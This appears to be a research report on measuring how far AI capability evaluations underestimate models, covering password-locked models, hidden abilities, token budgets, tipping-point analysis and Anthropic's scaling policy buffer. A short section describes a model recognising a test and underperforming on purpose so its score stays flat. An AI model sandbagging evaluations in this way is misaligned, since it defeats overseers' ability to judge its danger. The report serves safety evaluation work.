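Fixing just one of the errors can make the verdict worse. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 52%, weak elicitation lowers its score by 12 points, and leaked answers raise it by 12. It scores 52%, and the developer correctly stops it. The developer then checks the test for faults, finds the leak, and replaces the affected questions. The model now scores 40% and passes. Because high scores prompt developers to look for faults, they are more likely to remove the errors that had been offsetting the gap.

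## Can the size of the elicitation gap be measured at all?

Every correction so far has relied on an assumed elicitation gap, such as the 12 points in the running example. Testers can estimate part of the real gap if they specify who would use the model, with which methods and over what period. They cannot set an upper limit on how much undiscovered methods might add. Some researchers conclude that tests can never show that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

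### The argument that a test gives only a lower bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart argue that a model that completes a task can evidently do it, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have been tested with the wrong method. To rule out the wrong method, testers would have to try every method. Even ten yes-or-no choices in the design of a scaffold produce 1,024 combinations. At about $3,550 for each round of AISI's hacking exercises, trying them all with just one prompt would cost about $3.6 million.

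A low score does not indicate how much a better elicitation method would raise it. Barnett and Thiergart report that the Google scaffold mentioned earlier raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate from 5% to 71%, even with a single attempt at each task.

The size of the gap is especially hard to judge when a task has many steps. If a model's success rate at each of 20 steps rises from 80% to 95%, its chance of completing the task rises from about 1% to 36%. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model that narrowly fails at every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from material in its prompt.

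It is also unclear what counts as an ability the model already has. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because it supplies the ability. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) warns that testers can unknowingly credit a model with an ability it learned during the test. The distinction matters less for a misuse threshold, because if an attacker could supply the same dictionary, the model would be just as dangerous as one that already had the ability.

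Some researchers accept that strict guarantees are impossible but think that testers can estimate probabilities. On this view, how much a failed search proves depends on how likely it was to find the ability if the model had it. Suppose testers initially think there is a 30% chance that a model has a certain ability. If their methods would find it 80% of the time, a failed search lowers that chance to 8%. If their methods would find it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 26%. Sceptics reply that nobody knows how often the methods would find an ability that is there, so the final probability would be little more than expert intuition.

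### Hiding an ability and trying to recover it

Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting an ability in a model and asking testers to find it. Greenblatt and colleagues did this with password-locked models. They trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They knew the model's score with the password, so they could calculate how much of the hidden ability each elicitation method recovered. If a model scores 60% with the password and 20% without it, and testers who lack the password raise its score to 50%, they have recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points and left a gap of 10.

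Fine-tuning worked well when good examples were available. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, training the model on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains little information. Training on examples from one subject also unlocked performance in others, even when each subject had its own password.

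Poor examples left much of the ability hidden, no matter how many the researchers used. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3 for weapons and hacking risks, because Anthropic fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier version of Claude. If the new model could do better than the old one, training it to imitate the old one might not reveal its full ability.

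Reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers, recovered most of the hidden ability on programming tasks. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model was imitating a model that almost never solved a problem, because there were too few successes to reinforce.

In later experiments, researchers hid abilities more thoroughly with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen requests. On multiple-choice questions related to weapons of mass destruction, prompting could still recover the hidden knowledge, and combinations of techniques did better than single ones. On programming problems, only further training worked, whether it used correct solutions or taught the model not to refuse. Adjusting the model's internal signals while it ran did not work. A team that relied only on prompts would therefore have missed the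 hidden programming ability.

These experiments are most informative when the testers fail, because a team that misses a planted ability would probably miss some natural ones too. For this reason, METR suggests checking an evaluation procedure on a password-locked model. Success is weaker evidence, because even a team that finds 20 out of 20 planted abilities has shown, with 95% confidence, only that it finds at least 86% of abilities planted in the same way.

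Natural abilities may be harder to recover than password-locked ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the hidden task well before locking them, which may have made the ability easier to recover. The locked models also imitated weak but genuine attempts, which reinforcement learning could then improve. In a toy experiment with very small models, those locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as those locked afterwards. A password can also hide only what the model could already do with the right prompt, so the method cannot measure what an attacker might add with tools or a better scaffold.

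### Re-testing an old model with later methods

Testers can measure past elicitation gaps by retesting an old model with newer methods. If only the scaffold around the trained model has changed, any real gain must come from elicitation.

METR (2024) tested versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and estimation puzzles. The version that OpenAI had trained only to predict text succeeded 5% of the time. The June 2023 version, which had received further training to follow instructions, succeeded 30% of the time with a similarly simple scaffold. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the success rate to 38%, but the gain was too small to be statistically significant.

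METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once it has had competent training as an agent. But METR left out several obvious techniques and could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, so someone with the weights might have gained more. The tasks also did not focus on dangerous abilities, where OpenAI may have left more room for improvement. On the other hand, some of the measured differences may be too large, because METR chose tasks that were likely to be neither trivial nor impossible for these agents.

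Other comparisons have found larger gaps. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 29-point difference between low and high elicitation of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified. A developer would allow for 8 points if it based its estimate on METR's result and 29 if it used this comparison.

A longer record of past gains would help. Suppose a developer re-tests ten old models, each a year after its release, and records how much each has gained. If the newest model is in effect another draw from the same population, the chance that it will gain more than all ten is 1 in 11, or 9%. With 19 old models, the chance is 5%. The developer could then use the largest recorded gain as an upper estimate of the newest model's gain over one year, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

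This reasoning fails if the new model differs from the old ones in a relevant way. Recent models use large token budgets better than older models did, so a scaffold that keeps an agent working for days may greatly improve a 2026 model even if it adds nothing to a 2023 one. A re-test after one year also misses the methods that people will discover in the second year. Earlier results are often unusable as a baseline too, because few of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor audited disclosed their settings.

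In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel try to predict these later gains using the compute-equivalent measure from the survey by Davidson and colleagues. They describe their write-up as preparation for experiments, with a lot of guesswork. To check how good such predictions are, METR recommends that testers state what they expect further elicitation to achieve and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. A second team then tries to achieve such an improvement, and later results show whether the prediction was right.

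### Counting the failures that look fixable

METR's distinction between spurious and real failures also lets testers estimate a gap without doing all the elicitation. They read the records of failed attempts and count failures that have an easy fix as successes. In the running example, a model succeeds in 80 of 200 attempts. If 30 of its 120 failures look spurious, its estimated score rises from 40% to 55%, which is above the 50% threshold.

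The estimate depends on how many of those failures testers could fix. One estimate, based on experience with earlier models, is that a small amount of work fixes about half of the failures METR classes as spurious. If so, the model in the example would score 47.5%, with a one-sided upper limit of about 53%. The method also misses failures without a visible cause, as when a model competently pursues a mediocre plan.

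When many failures look fixable and time is short, testers may be unable to produce an estimate. METR tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in 2024 and found that the models did no better than the best public model it had already evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. A few days of work on the scaffold had improved performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable when METR's access ended.

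### Raising the budget until the score stops rising

Testers can measure the part of the gap that comes from a small inference budget by giving the model more tokens until its score levels off. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether a model still solves new tasks as its budget grows. The minimum changes from one generation of models to the next. By July 2026, the latest models' scores on AISI's hacking exercises were still rising beyond 100 million tokens.

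A plateau shows that more tokens do not help with the current setup, but a different setup might remove it. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4 levelled off before the 5-million-token limit when it received no feedback on its answers, but was still improving at the limit when it was told whether each answer was right. The plateau on HealthBench also depended on the setup, since splitting the tokens among ten attempts raised scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that this plateau could reflect missing medical knowledge, an automatic grader that could not recognise better answers, or an unsuitable scaffold, but the curve looks the same in each case.

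A model's training can also produce a plateau. *Budget Internalization* (2026) trained small models on mathematics problems with a fixed limit on the length of each attempt, for example 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. An attempt that reached the limit without a final answer earned no reward, so training favoured finishing within it. The paper's title describes the result as a trade of "test-time scaling for in-budget accuracy", meaning that the models do better within the limit but gain less from tokens beyond it. Someone with access to the weights could presumably train the model further with a higher limit, so even a plateau that appears with every scaffold may not be permanent.

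Testers can at least check whether the curve levels off in the same place when they change the scaffold, provide feedback or split the budget. If it does, they have better reason to attribute the plateau to the model, though they still know nothing about setups they did not try.

Runs with very large token budgets are expensive, so AISI would like to extrapolate from cheaper ones. The hypothetical model from the discussion of budgets succeeds 30% of the time with 50 million tokens and gains 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, it would reach 48% with 500 million tokens, but if the gain per doubling halved after 50 million, it would reach only 39%. If the capability threshold were 45%, whether the model was judged to cross it would depend on which forecast the developer used.

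Some evidence suggests that gains do slow down. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) examines four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It measures improvement in Elo points, a chess scale on which a 400-point lead means winning about 10 times out of 11. The agents can be compared with repeated independent attempts. If one person keeps the best of ten attempts and another makes a single attempt, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best, so the first person wins 10 times out of 11. Repeated sampling therefore gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in budget. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but at the largest budgets they all gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase.

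If growth in success rates slows in a similar way, a straight-line forecast will overstate what a model can do with a large budget, which risks a false alarm rather than a false pass. But a forecast can also be too low. Models solved some of AISI's hacking tasks only with more than 10 million tokens, so shorter runs would have shown only failures on those tasks, with no trend to extrapolate. Even an accurate forecast covers only the effect of the budget, not that of a better scaffold.

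### Treating well-practised tasks as a ceiling

Another method is to assume that a model could do as well on messy tasks as on those it practised in reinforcement learning. A participant in the online discussion *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* proposed this method. "Overhang" here means ability that nobody has yet brought out. If a model scores 60% on practised programming tasks and 35% on tasks whose results are hard to check, its elicitation gap on the hard-to-check tasks would be at most 25 points.

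Elicitation may explain little of the difference between the two scores. Participants disagreed about this for VendingBench, in which a model runs a simulated vending machine business, and AI Village, in which models pursue open-ended goals on a computer. One blamed many of the models' mistakes there on poor elicitation, since the same mistakes were much rarer in Claude Code, a programming product with a better scaffold and more relevant training, but found the effect hard to quantify. Another replied that models are worse at using a computer's graphical interface than at programming. If so, the true gap is smaller than 25 points, and the estimate is too cautious but still safe.

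The estimate is unsafe if a model can do better on the unpractised task than on the practised one. Language models are trained on far more biology than any person has read, so their skill at programming does not necessarily limit what they could do in biology. The participant who proposed the ceiling accepted that models might have such unusual superhuman abilities but had not seen clear examples. The ceiling also depends on the attacker spending no more on inference than the developer spent on training. The same participant estimated that a vast inference budget could bring out abilities that would otherwise appear 6 to 12 months later.

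Progress has also made the ceiling less useful. When the discussion took place, GPT-5 was a leading model, and assuming that models did everything as well as they programmed was not very alarming. The best models can now complete week-long programming tasks, so a developer that assumed equal skill at every dangerous task would probably have to treat its model as above many thresholds, whatever the tests showed.

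### Using a test team stronger than the attacker

A developer may not need to know the size of the gap if its own testers are better at elicitation than the attackers it is worried about. The developer then aims for a measured score M at least as high as C, the score those attackers would reach. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work for misuse in principle, but they consider it extremely likely that current evaluations fall short.

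The case is strongest against amateurs. A hundred full-time testers can put in more work than a lone attacker, and most of them will be more skilled. As long as the weights are secure, the developer can also give the testers advantages that outsiders lack, such as permission to fine-tune the model or a version of it that does not refuse requests.

Large numbers of users are harder to match. Ten testers working full-time for two weeks put in 800 hours, while a thousand hobbyists spending five hours each put in 5,000, and only one of them has to find a good method and publish it. Palisade's first hacking contest showed how easily this can happen, as most of the AI agents entered beat Palisade's own. A developer can respond by repeating its tests whenever somebody publishes a better method, and strengthening its safeguards if necessary. That works for a model on the developer's own servers,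 but nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

A developer also cannot easily show that its elicitation team is better than a state's, because, as Barnett and Thiergart note, the relevant information is classified. They add that a state may not bother to elicit a model no better than its own experts, since it can use the experts instead. That reassurance no longer applies once a model exceeds those experts or makes their work much cheaper.

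The comparison must also cover the same period. One critic in the overhang discussion argued that today's testers would have to outperform both their contemporaries and the engineers of the next two, five or ten years. That standard is too demanding for a model that the developer will retest every six months and can withdraw, but it seems about right for a model with public weights.

### Models that underperform on purpose

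All these methods work best if the gap shrinks gradually as testers put in more effort. That assumption would fail if a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly. Its score could stay flat through many improvements to the scaffold and then jump in real use, so a plateau would no longer be evidence of a limit. Fine-tuning may overcome this where people can supply good examples or recognise good answers. Barnett and Thiergart point out that it helps much less with abilities beyond what people can demonstrate, such as finding a kind of security flaw that nobody has seen before. A stronger test team is no safeguard either if the concern is what the model might do by itself, because the model may use its abilities better than any human tester.

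### What a usable estimate has to specify

Testers could estimate a specific gap, such as how much higher a group of five people could score on a set of hacking exercises within a year, with ordinary access to the model, $50,000 and the methods published so far. A test team can stand in for the group, and budget curves show roughly what the money would buy. Re-tests of older models indicate how much another year of published methods might add, though the new model may gain more than its predecessors did. The estimate needs an expiry date, because the developer will have to repeat the work when the year ends or a much better scaffold appears.

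No comparable estimate exists for a state with secret methods, for a model whose weights will remain public indefinitely, or for a model that may be deliberately underperforming. The gap is also hard to measure for biological thresholds, because re-testing an old model's effect on novices in a laboratory requires repeating a long and expensive trial, whereas testers can cheaply try a new method on a task that a computer can check. In such cases, a developer can still calculate how large the gap would have to be to change the verdict.

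## How large must the gap be to overturn a below-threshold verdict?

In the running example, an elicitation gap of 4.3 percentage points would overturn the below-threshold verdict, and testers have often measured larger gaps. This calculation is a tipping-point analysis, in which the analyst works out how large an unknown bias would have to be to change the conclusion, then judges whether a bias of that size is plausible. Medical statisticians use the method when they cannot estimate the size of an error from their data.

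### Missing patients and hidden causes

*Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues, 2025) traces the first formal analysis of this type to a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues on smoking and lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suspected that certain genes might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Nobody could measure such genes, but researchers could calculate how strong their influence would have to be to explain the link.

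Clinical trials have a similar problem when patients drop out, because nobody knows how they would have fared. Statisticians often assume that they would have done as well as similar patients who stayed. The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) describes how to test this assumption by adding a penalty, Δ (delta), to the outcomes filled in for the missing patients. Suppose a drug improves symptoms by 6 points more than a placebo, with a 95% interval of 2 to 10, and a fifth of the patients on the drug drop out. If those patients did Δ points worse than assumed, the average benefit falls by Δ/5. The lower limit of the interval reaches zero when Δ is 10 points, and the estimate reaches zero when Δ is 30. If a Δ of 10 is plausible, the council would treat the result as equivocal.

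Liublinska and Rubin's *Enhanced Tipping-Point Displays* credits Yan, Lee and Li (2009) with introducing the method for trials in which each outcome is a success or a failure. The method uses a grid with one cell for each possible combination of the number of successes among the missing patients in each group, and marks the cells that would change the conclusion. In a simulated trial with 9 patients missing from the treatment group and 27 from the control group, the grid has 280 cells.

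Guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, now gives tipping-point analysis as one way to describe how robust a trial's result is. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) reports that regulatory reviewers increasingly request it. *Estimating treatment effects in clinical studies of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the evoke and evoke+ Alzheimer's trials include such analyses.

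Rosenbaum's bounds (1987) apply to studies that pair each treated person with an untreated person who has similar measured characteristics. If no hidden difference influenced who received the treatment, both members of a pair were equally likely to receive it. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) limits how much a hidden difference could have changed those odds. A Γ of 1 means the odds were even, and a Γ of 2 means one member could have had a two-thirds chance of treatment.

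Suppose exactly one member of each of 100 matched pairs fell ill, and in 70 pairs it was the treated member. Chance alone would rarely produce such a split. But the result is no longer significant at the 5% level if Γ is above about 1.6, and a Γ of 2.3 could produce a 70–30 split on average even if the treatment had no effect. This calculation assumes that every pair has the worst hidden bias Γ allows. *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) points out that this is too pessimistic if only a few pairs have a large hidden bias.

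### The E-value

VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, introduced a measure called the E-value for hidden causes of this kind. In their main example, formula-fed infants were 3.9 times as likely to die of a respiratory infection as breastfed infants, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 8.7. The study had not adjusted for smoking, which may go with both less breastfeeding and more infant deaths. Suppose smoking multiplies the risk of death by at most a, and is at most b times as common among mothers who use formula. It could then inflate the risk ratio by at most a factor of:

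B = a × b / (a + b − 1)

If a is 4 and b is 2, B is 1.6, so the true ratio is at least 3.9/1.6, or 2.4. Smoking of that strength could not explain away the whole association. The E-value is the value that a and b would both need for B to equal the observed risk ratio, RR:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value is about 7.3 for the ratio of 3.9 and 3.0 for its lower confidence limit of 1.8. A hidden cause that multiplied both the risk of death and the use of formula by less than 3.0 could not bring even the lower limit down to 1.

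A highly statistically significant result can still have a low E-value. Breastfed children had a 20% lower risk of leukemia, with a p-value below 0.001, but the E-value for the confidence limit was 1.4. The association between breastfeeding and less ovarian cancer had weaker statistical evidence (p = 0.006), but the corresponding E-value was higher, at 1.8. A larger study can bring the E-value for the confidence limit closer to that for the estimate, but it cannot keep raising both indefinitely.

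### The procedure for a capability test

The nearest medical equivalent to a tipping point for a capability test is the G-value, which Fang and colleagues describe as the distance between "no effect" and the nearest confidence limit. In a capability test, the threshold takes the place of "no effect". The calculation has four steps:

1. Fix the decision rule. In the running example, a model passes if its one-sided 95% upper limit is below 50%.
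2. Subtract the upper limit from the threshold, and then do the same with the score itself.
3. Convert the results into a unit of effort, such as extra tokens or repaired failures.
4. Compare them with elicitation gaps that testers have measured elsewhere.

The model in the running example succeeded at 40% of 200 tasks, and its upper limit was 45.7%. An elicitation gap of 4.3 points would bring the upper limit to the 50% threshold, so the developer could no longer rule out that the model had reached it. A gap of 10 points would bring the score itself to 50%, and the model would then be about as likely to be above the threshold as below it.

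More data makes the verdict harder to overturn, but only up to a point, as with the E-value. If the model had succeeded at 40% of 2,000 tasks, the upper limit would be 41.8%, and it would take a gap of 8.2 points to overturn the verdict. At the same success rate, adding more tasks could not raise the required gap above 10 points.

The subtraction requires a numerical threshold, so it can't be done for verdicts without a clear cut-off, such as Anthropic's on Claude Mythos 5.2. In other cases the tipping point is zero because the interval already includes the threshold, as it would in the large laboratory trial if the threshold were a doubling of novices' success rate.

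### From percentage points to effort

The gap is simplest to express as a number of failed attempts. The decision rule stops a model at 89 successes, so the verdict changes if nine of the 120 failures become successes. By the estimate mentioned earlier, a small amount of work fixes about half of the failures that METR classes as spurious, so about 18 spurious failures would be enough to overturn the verdict.

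To convert points into tokens, a tester needs to know how quickly the score rises with the token budget. In AISI's illustration, success rises from 5% with 2 million tokens to 30% with 50 million, or 25 / log₁₀ 25 ≈ 18 points for each tenfold increase. At this slope, a 4.3-point gap corresponds to using 1.7 times as many tokens (10^(4.3/18)), and a 10-point gap to using 3.6 times as many.

This slope comes from a different setting, in which AISI was illustrating a possible result on hacking tasks. The model in the running example is invented. The table shows how the answer changes with slopes calculated from the average gains McFadyen and colleagues found on other benchmarks.

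| Source of the slope | Points per tenfold increase in tokens | Tokens needed to bring the upper limit to 50% | Tokens needed to bring the score to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking illustration | 18 | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 2.3 times | 7 times |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 6 | 5 times | 39 times |
| HealthBench | 0.1 | no realistic budget | no realistic budget |

The same 4.3 points could therefore be easy or impossible to gain with extra tokens alone. A developer should use its own model's slope at the cap if it has measured one. Even then, the conversion accounts only for a larger token budget, not for better scaffolds or tools.

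If the threshold is a time horizon, the gap needed to overturn the verdict is the ratio of the threshold to the upper limit of the model's measured horizon. If the threshold is 16 hours and the upper limit is 4 hours, the verdict changes if the test understated the horizon fourfold. In AISI's hacking tests, a larger token budget lengthened time horizons sevenfold, so a verdict based on the smaller budget would be unreliable.

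A developer can also compare the tipping point with the improvement its own testers have already achieved. In an example from Fang and colleagues, a hidden bias would have to be 2.89 times as large as the bias already removed by adjusting for known factors to reach the tipping point. If better prompts and tools had raised the model's score from 32% to 40% before the final test, a further improvement about half as large would overturn the verdict.

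### How the tipping points compare with measured gaps

Percentage points can mislead when tests start from different scores. An 8-point gain eliminates most of the remaining failures when the score starts at 90%, but few of them when it starts at 30%. For success-or-failure outcomes, the National Research Council suggests a scale based on odds, the number of successes per failure. The table gives both measures for the running example and for several re-tests described earlier.

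| Change in score | Points | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| **Running example, upper limit reaches 50%** | 4.3 | 1.19 |
| GPT-4 with METR's improved scaffold, 30% to 38% | 8 | 1.43 |
| GPT-5.4 with a different scaffold, 69.7% to 77.0% | 7.3 | 1.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with a different scaffold, 45.9% to 55.4% | 9.5 | 1.46 |
| **Running example, score reaches 50%** | 10 | 1.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a specialised scaffold, 34% to 68% | 34 | 4.13 |

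On either scale, all four measured gains would overturn the below-threshold verdict, but only the last would make it likely that the model had reached the threshold. However, Zhang and colleagues chose most of these cases to support an argument, and METR's gain could be due to chance. Larger token budgets added very little on two programming benchmarks where budgets were already generous. A developer with equally thorough elicitation could argue that its remaining gap is below 4.3 points, but would need evidence from its own re-tests.

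The gap also does not have to affect every task. Suppose the model in the running example, like Palisade's agent in the second hacking contest, could not interact with other machines, but would solve half of the tasks that require this if it could. Fixing the problem would change the verdict even if those tasks made up only 9% of the test.

### Two unknown errors

The method also works when leaked answers or faulty scoring may have raised the score. The tester adds the elicitation gap to the score and subtracts the upward error. In the table, "below" means the corrected score's upper limit is under 50%, "at or above" means the corrected score is at least 50%, and "unclear" means the corrected score is under 50% but its upper limit is not.

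| Elicitation gap | No upward error | Upward error of 5 points | Upward error of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | below | below | below |
| 5 points | unclear | below | below |
| 10 points | at or above | unclear | below |
| 15 points | at or above | at or above | unclear |
| 20 points | at or above | at or above | at or above |

The below-threshold verdict holds as long as the gap exceeds the upward error by less than 4.3 points. If the upward error is 5 points, a gap of 9.3 points overturns the verdict. Evidence about either error rules out part of the table. For example, if a check for leaked questions and cheating shows that the upward error is at most 5 points, the last column no longer applies, and a 10-point gap overturns the verdict in both remaining columns.

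The FDA guidance cautions that changing several assumptions at once makes it hard to tell which one changed the result. A developer should therefore report both the table and the 4.3-point figure for the elicitation gap alone. Otherwise, a generous allowance for upward error could hide how little under-elicitation would change the verdict.

### How much a tipping point can settle

A tipping point shows how large the gap must be to overturn the verdict, but not how likely a gap of that size is. Liublinska and Rubin criticize the original grid for missing patients for the same reason, since it doesn't show how likely each cell is. Their improved version adds historical results and the predictions of several statistical models. A tester could similarly mark measured gaps on the table above.

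People who have a view about the size of the gap can also calculate their own probability that it exceeds each tipping point. If every gap from 0 to 24 points is equally likely, there is an 82% chance that the gap exceeds 4.3 points and a 58% chance that it exceeds 10. If the range is 0 to 8 points instead, the chances are 46% and zero. People who disagree about the range can still use the same tipping points, but a developer that published only a final probability would have to choose the range for everyone.

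Someone still has to decide what is plausible. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine clinical trials that had applied a penalty to missing outcomes, but only two gave any reason for its size. *Calibrating confounding strength in sensitivity models for weighting estimators* (2025) describes the difficulty of choosing a value as a major obstacle to using such methods. VanderWeele and Ding argue that an investigator who reports an E-value does not choose the strength of the hidden cause, so readers can judge whether it is plausible. This removes one opportunity for investigators to make a result look robust, but it leaves the judgment to readers.

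Their judgment can at least be based on evidence. *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* advises researchers to name specific hidden causes and compare the E-value with associations that others have measured. Fang and colleagues recommend choosing a benchmark in the analysis plan, based on published research, earlier results, the study's own data or outside data. For a capability test, these could be published elicitation gains, re-tests of the developer's previous models, the gains its testers achieved on the current model, and the gains of an independent team. The benchmark would then resemble a safety margin fixed in advance, which the next section covers.

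There is no general cut-off for a safe tipping point. VanderWeele and Ding refuse to propose one for the E-value because they think the 5% cut-off for p-values has done enough harm. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies*, on questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health, labels results "unstable" below 5 points and "stable" above 10. But these figures are only illustrative, and the paper recommends adapting them to the smallest difference that matters to patients. A capability test would likewise need its own cut-off, based on the smallest difference that matters in that setting.

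A developer could still make a weak result look strong by its choice of unit. If each attempt costs $2, an attacker who needs 70% more tokens spends only about $1.50 more per attempt, but "70% more tokens" sounds like a real obstacle. Standard errors can make the result look even stronger. With 2,000 tasks, the 8.2-point tipping point equals 7.5 standard errors, and that number would keep rising with more tasks, even though a 10-point gap would always be enough to overturn the verdict. The remedy is to choose the units before seeing the results and always include percentage points, so that readers can do their own conversions.

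More seriously, the measured gaps include only methods that somebody has already found, so comparing the tipping point with them is more useful for finding weak below-threshold verdicts than for confirming that a verdict is sound. If the tipping point is smaller than many known gaps, the verdict is clearly fragile, although this does not show that the model has reached the threshold. If the tipping point is larger than every known gap, a new scaffold or a model that underperforms on purpose could still overturn the verdict.

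A brief search found no AI evaluation report that has used the method. AISI comes close when it warns that a larger token budget could take a model across a capability threshold, but it does not calculate how much extra budget would overturn a particular verdict. It calls for testers to disclose their limits on tokens, steps, cost and time. Outsiders could calculate the tipping point themselves if they had those limits, a score, its standard error and a numerical threshold.

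## What corrections and safety margins have been proposed, and which are in use?

A developer can allow for under-elicitation by adding an estimated gap to the score, by requiring the score to stay a set distance below the capability threshold, or by putting as much effort into testing the model as the actors it is worried about would. Company policies now rely mostly on the third method and on judgment. Anthropic adopted a numerical margin in 2023 but dropped it a year later because its testers could not measure the distance to a threshold with any confidence.

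### Correcting, keeping a distance and matching the attacker

In the running example, a model scores 40%, with an upper limit of 45.7%, against a threshold of 50%. A developer that adds an estimated gap of 12 points to the score gets 52% and stops the model. This correction assumes that a gap found on earlier models or other tasks also applies to this one. If the new model gains much more from a good scaffold than the old ones did, the correction is too small.

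A developer that uses a safety margin might instead require the upper limit to be below 40%, which also stops the model. Subtracting 10 points from the threshold has the same effect as adding 10 points to the score. But a corrected score should be the best estimate of what the model can do, while a safety margin is a decision rule. The developer can therefore make the margin larger than the likely gap, perhaps because a false pass would do more harm than a false alarm, or because elicitation will improve before the next test. The margin fails if the actual gap is even larger. It also requires a test that measures how far the model is from the threshold, which is harder than determining which side it is on.

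A developer can match the attacker by improving the test rather than adjusting the score or the threshold. If its testers get at least as much out of the model as the feared actor would, no gap remains. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, a Princeton CITP article on the hacking experiments by Wei and colleagues, lists five methods that would make a reasonable minimum for hacking tests. They are the repeated attempts, prompt refinement and fine-tuning described earlier, along with allowing the agent more steps and redesigning its whole workflow.

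Matching fails when the attacker has more time, money or skill than the testers, or learns better methods later. It can also be expensive. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) puts the price of a single zero-day, a software flaw still unknown to its maker, at $50,000 to $100,000. Testers who want to buy one must compete with governments that bid up the price.

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

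Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), which sets out when the company will strengthen its safeguards, quantified its safety margin in effective compute. Effective compute is roughly the computation that a model's training would have taken without any improvements in training methods. If better methods make each unit of computation twice as useful, effective compute doubles even if the amount of computation stays the same.

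Anthropic planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It designed the tests to trigger early, aiming for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the trigger and the danger level. Suppose the tests trigger at 100 units and the danger begins at 600. A model tested at 99 units would just avoid the trigger. Its next test, at 396 units, would trigger before the model reached 600, and Anthropic would pause training unless stronger safeguards were ready.

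Anthropic intended the buffer mainly to cover training between tests, but also relied on it to allow for under-elicitation. If a released model proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop offering it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected that, because of the buffer, it would usually not need to withdraw the model.

That expectation looks optimistic for a model that has just avoided the trigger. By the next test, training may have used up a factor of four, leaving only a factor of 1.5 for the elicitation gap. Most of the methods Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would. Anthropic's testers would already have used the methods they knew, but the gain from one good new method could still exceed a factor of 1.5.

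Larger inference budgets could also use up the buffer. According to MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times more inference compute to perform as well. At that rate, an attacker could cancel the remaining factor of 1.5 by using 1.8 times as many tokens as the testers, and the whole sixfold buffer by using 12 times as many. AISI found that recent models improved with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The exchange rate varies between tasks, so the 1.8 and 12 are rough estimates.

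Version 1.0 also allowed for under-elicitation in other ways. It counted a model as dangerous if someone could make it dangerous with further fine-tuning, tools or scaffolds that cost less than 1% as much as its training. In the tests of autonomy, the model made ten attempts at each task and needed only one success to pass, because Anthropic reasoned that somebody could easily improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time. Passing half of the tasks would set off the alarm, and a model that succeeded on 6.7% of attempts would have an even chance of passing each task.

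Anthropic also budgeted roughly $1,000 per attempt, about the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Testers were to raise this budget to allow for known improvements they had not yet built, and to check the records of failed attempts for spurious failures.

### Why Anthropic dropped the number

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had not always complied. Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Available techniques could not confidently predict how far a model was from the threshold, so Anthropic had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking the model to reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. Anthropic considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track such omissions.

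Version 2.0, released at the same time, replaced the buffer and the 1% rule with more general requirements. Testers had to match the expected efforts of potential adversaries and estimate informally how much further training and research would improve the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the reason was that evaluation science was not mature enough to specify a precise buffer.

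A developer that cannot tell whether its model is threefold or tenfold below a threshold needs a margin more than one that can, even though a sixfold margin that nobody can verify is hard to defend. Anthropic could have kept a rough number and treated any model as over the threshold unless testers could show that it was far enough below. The next versions of its policy kept that rule but dropped the number.

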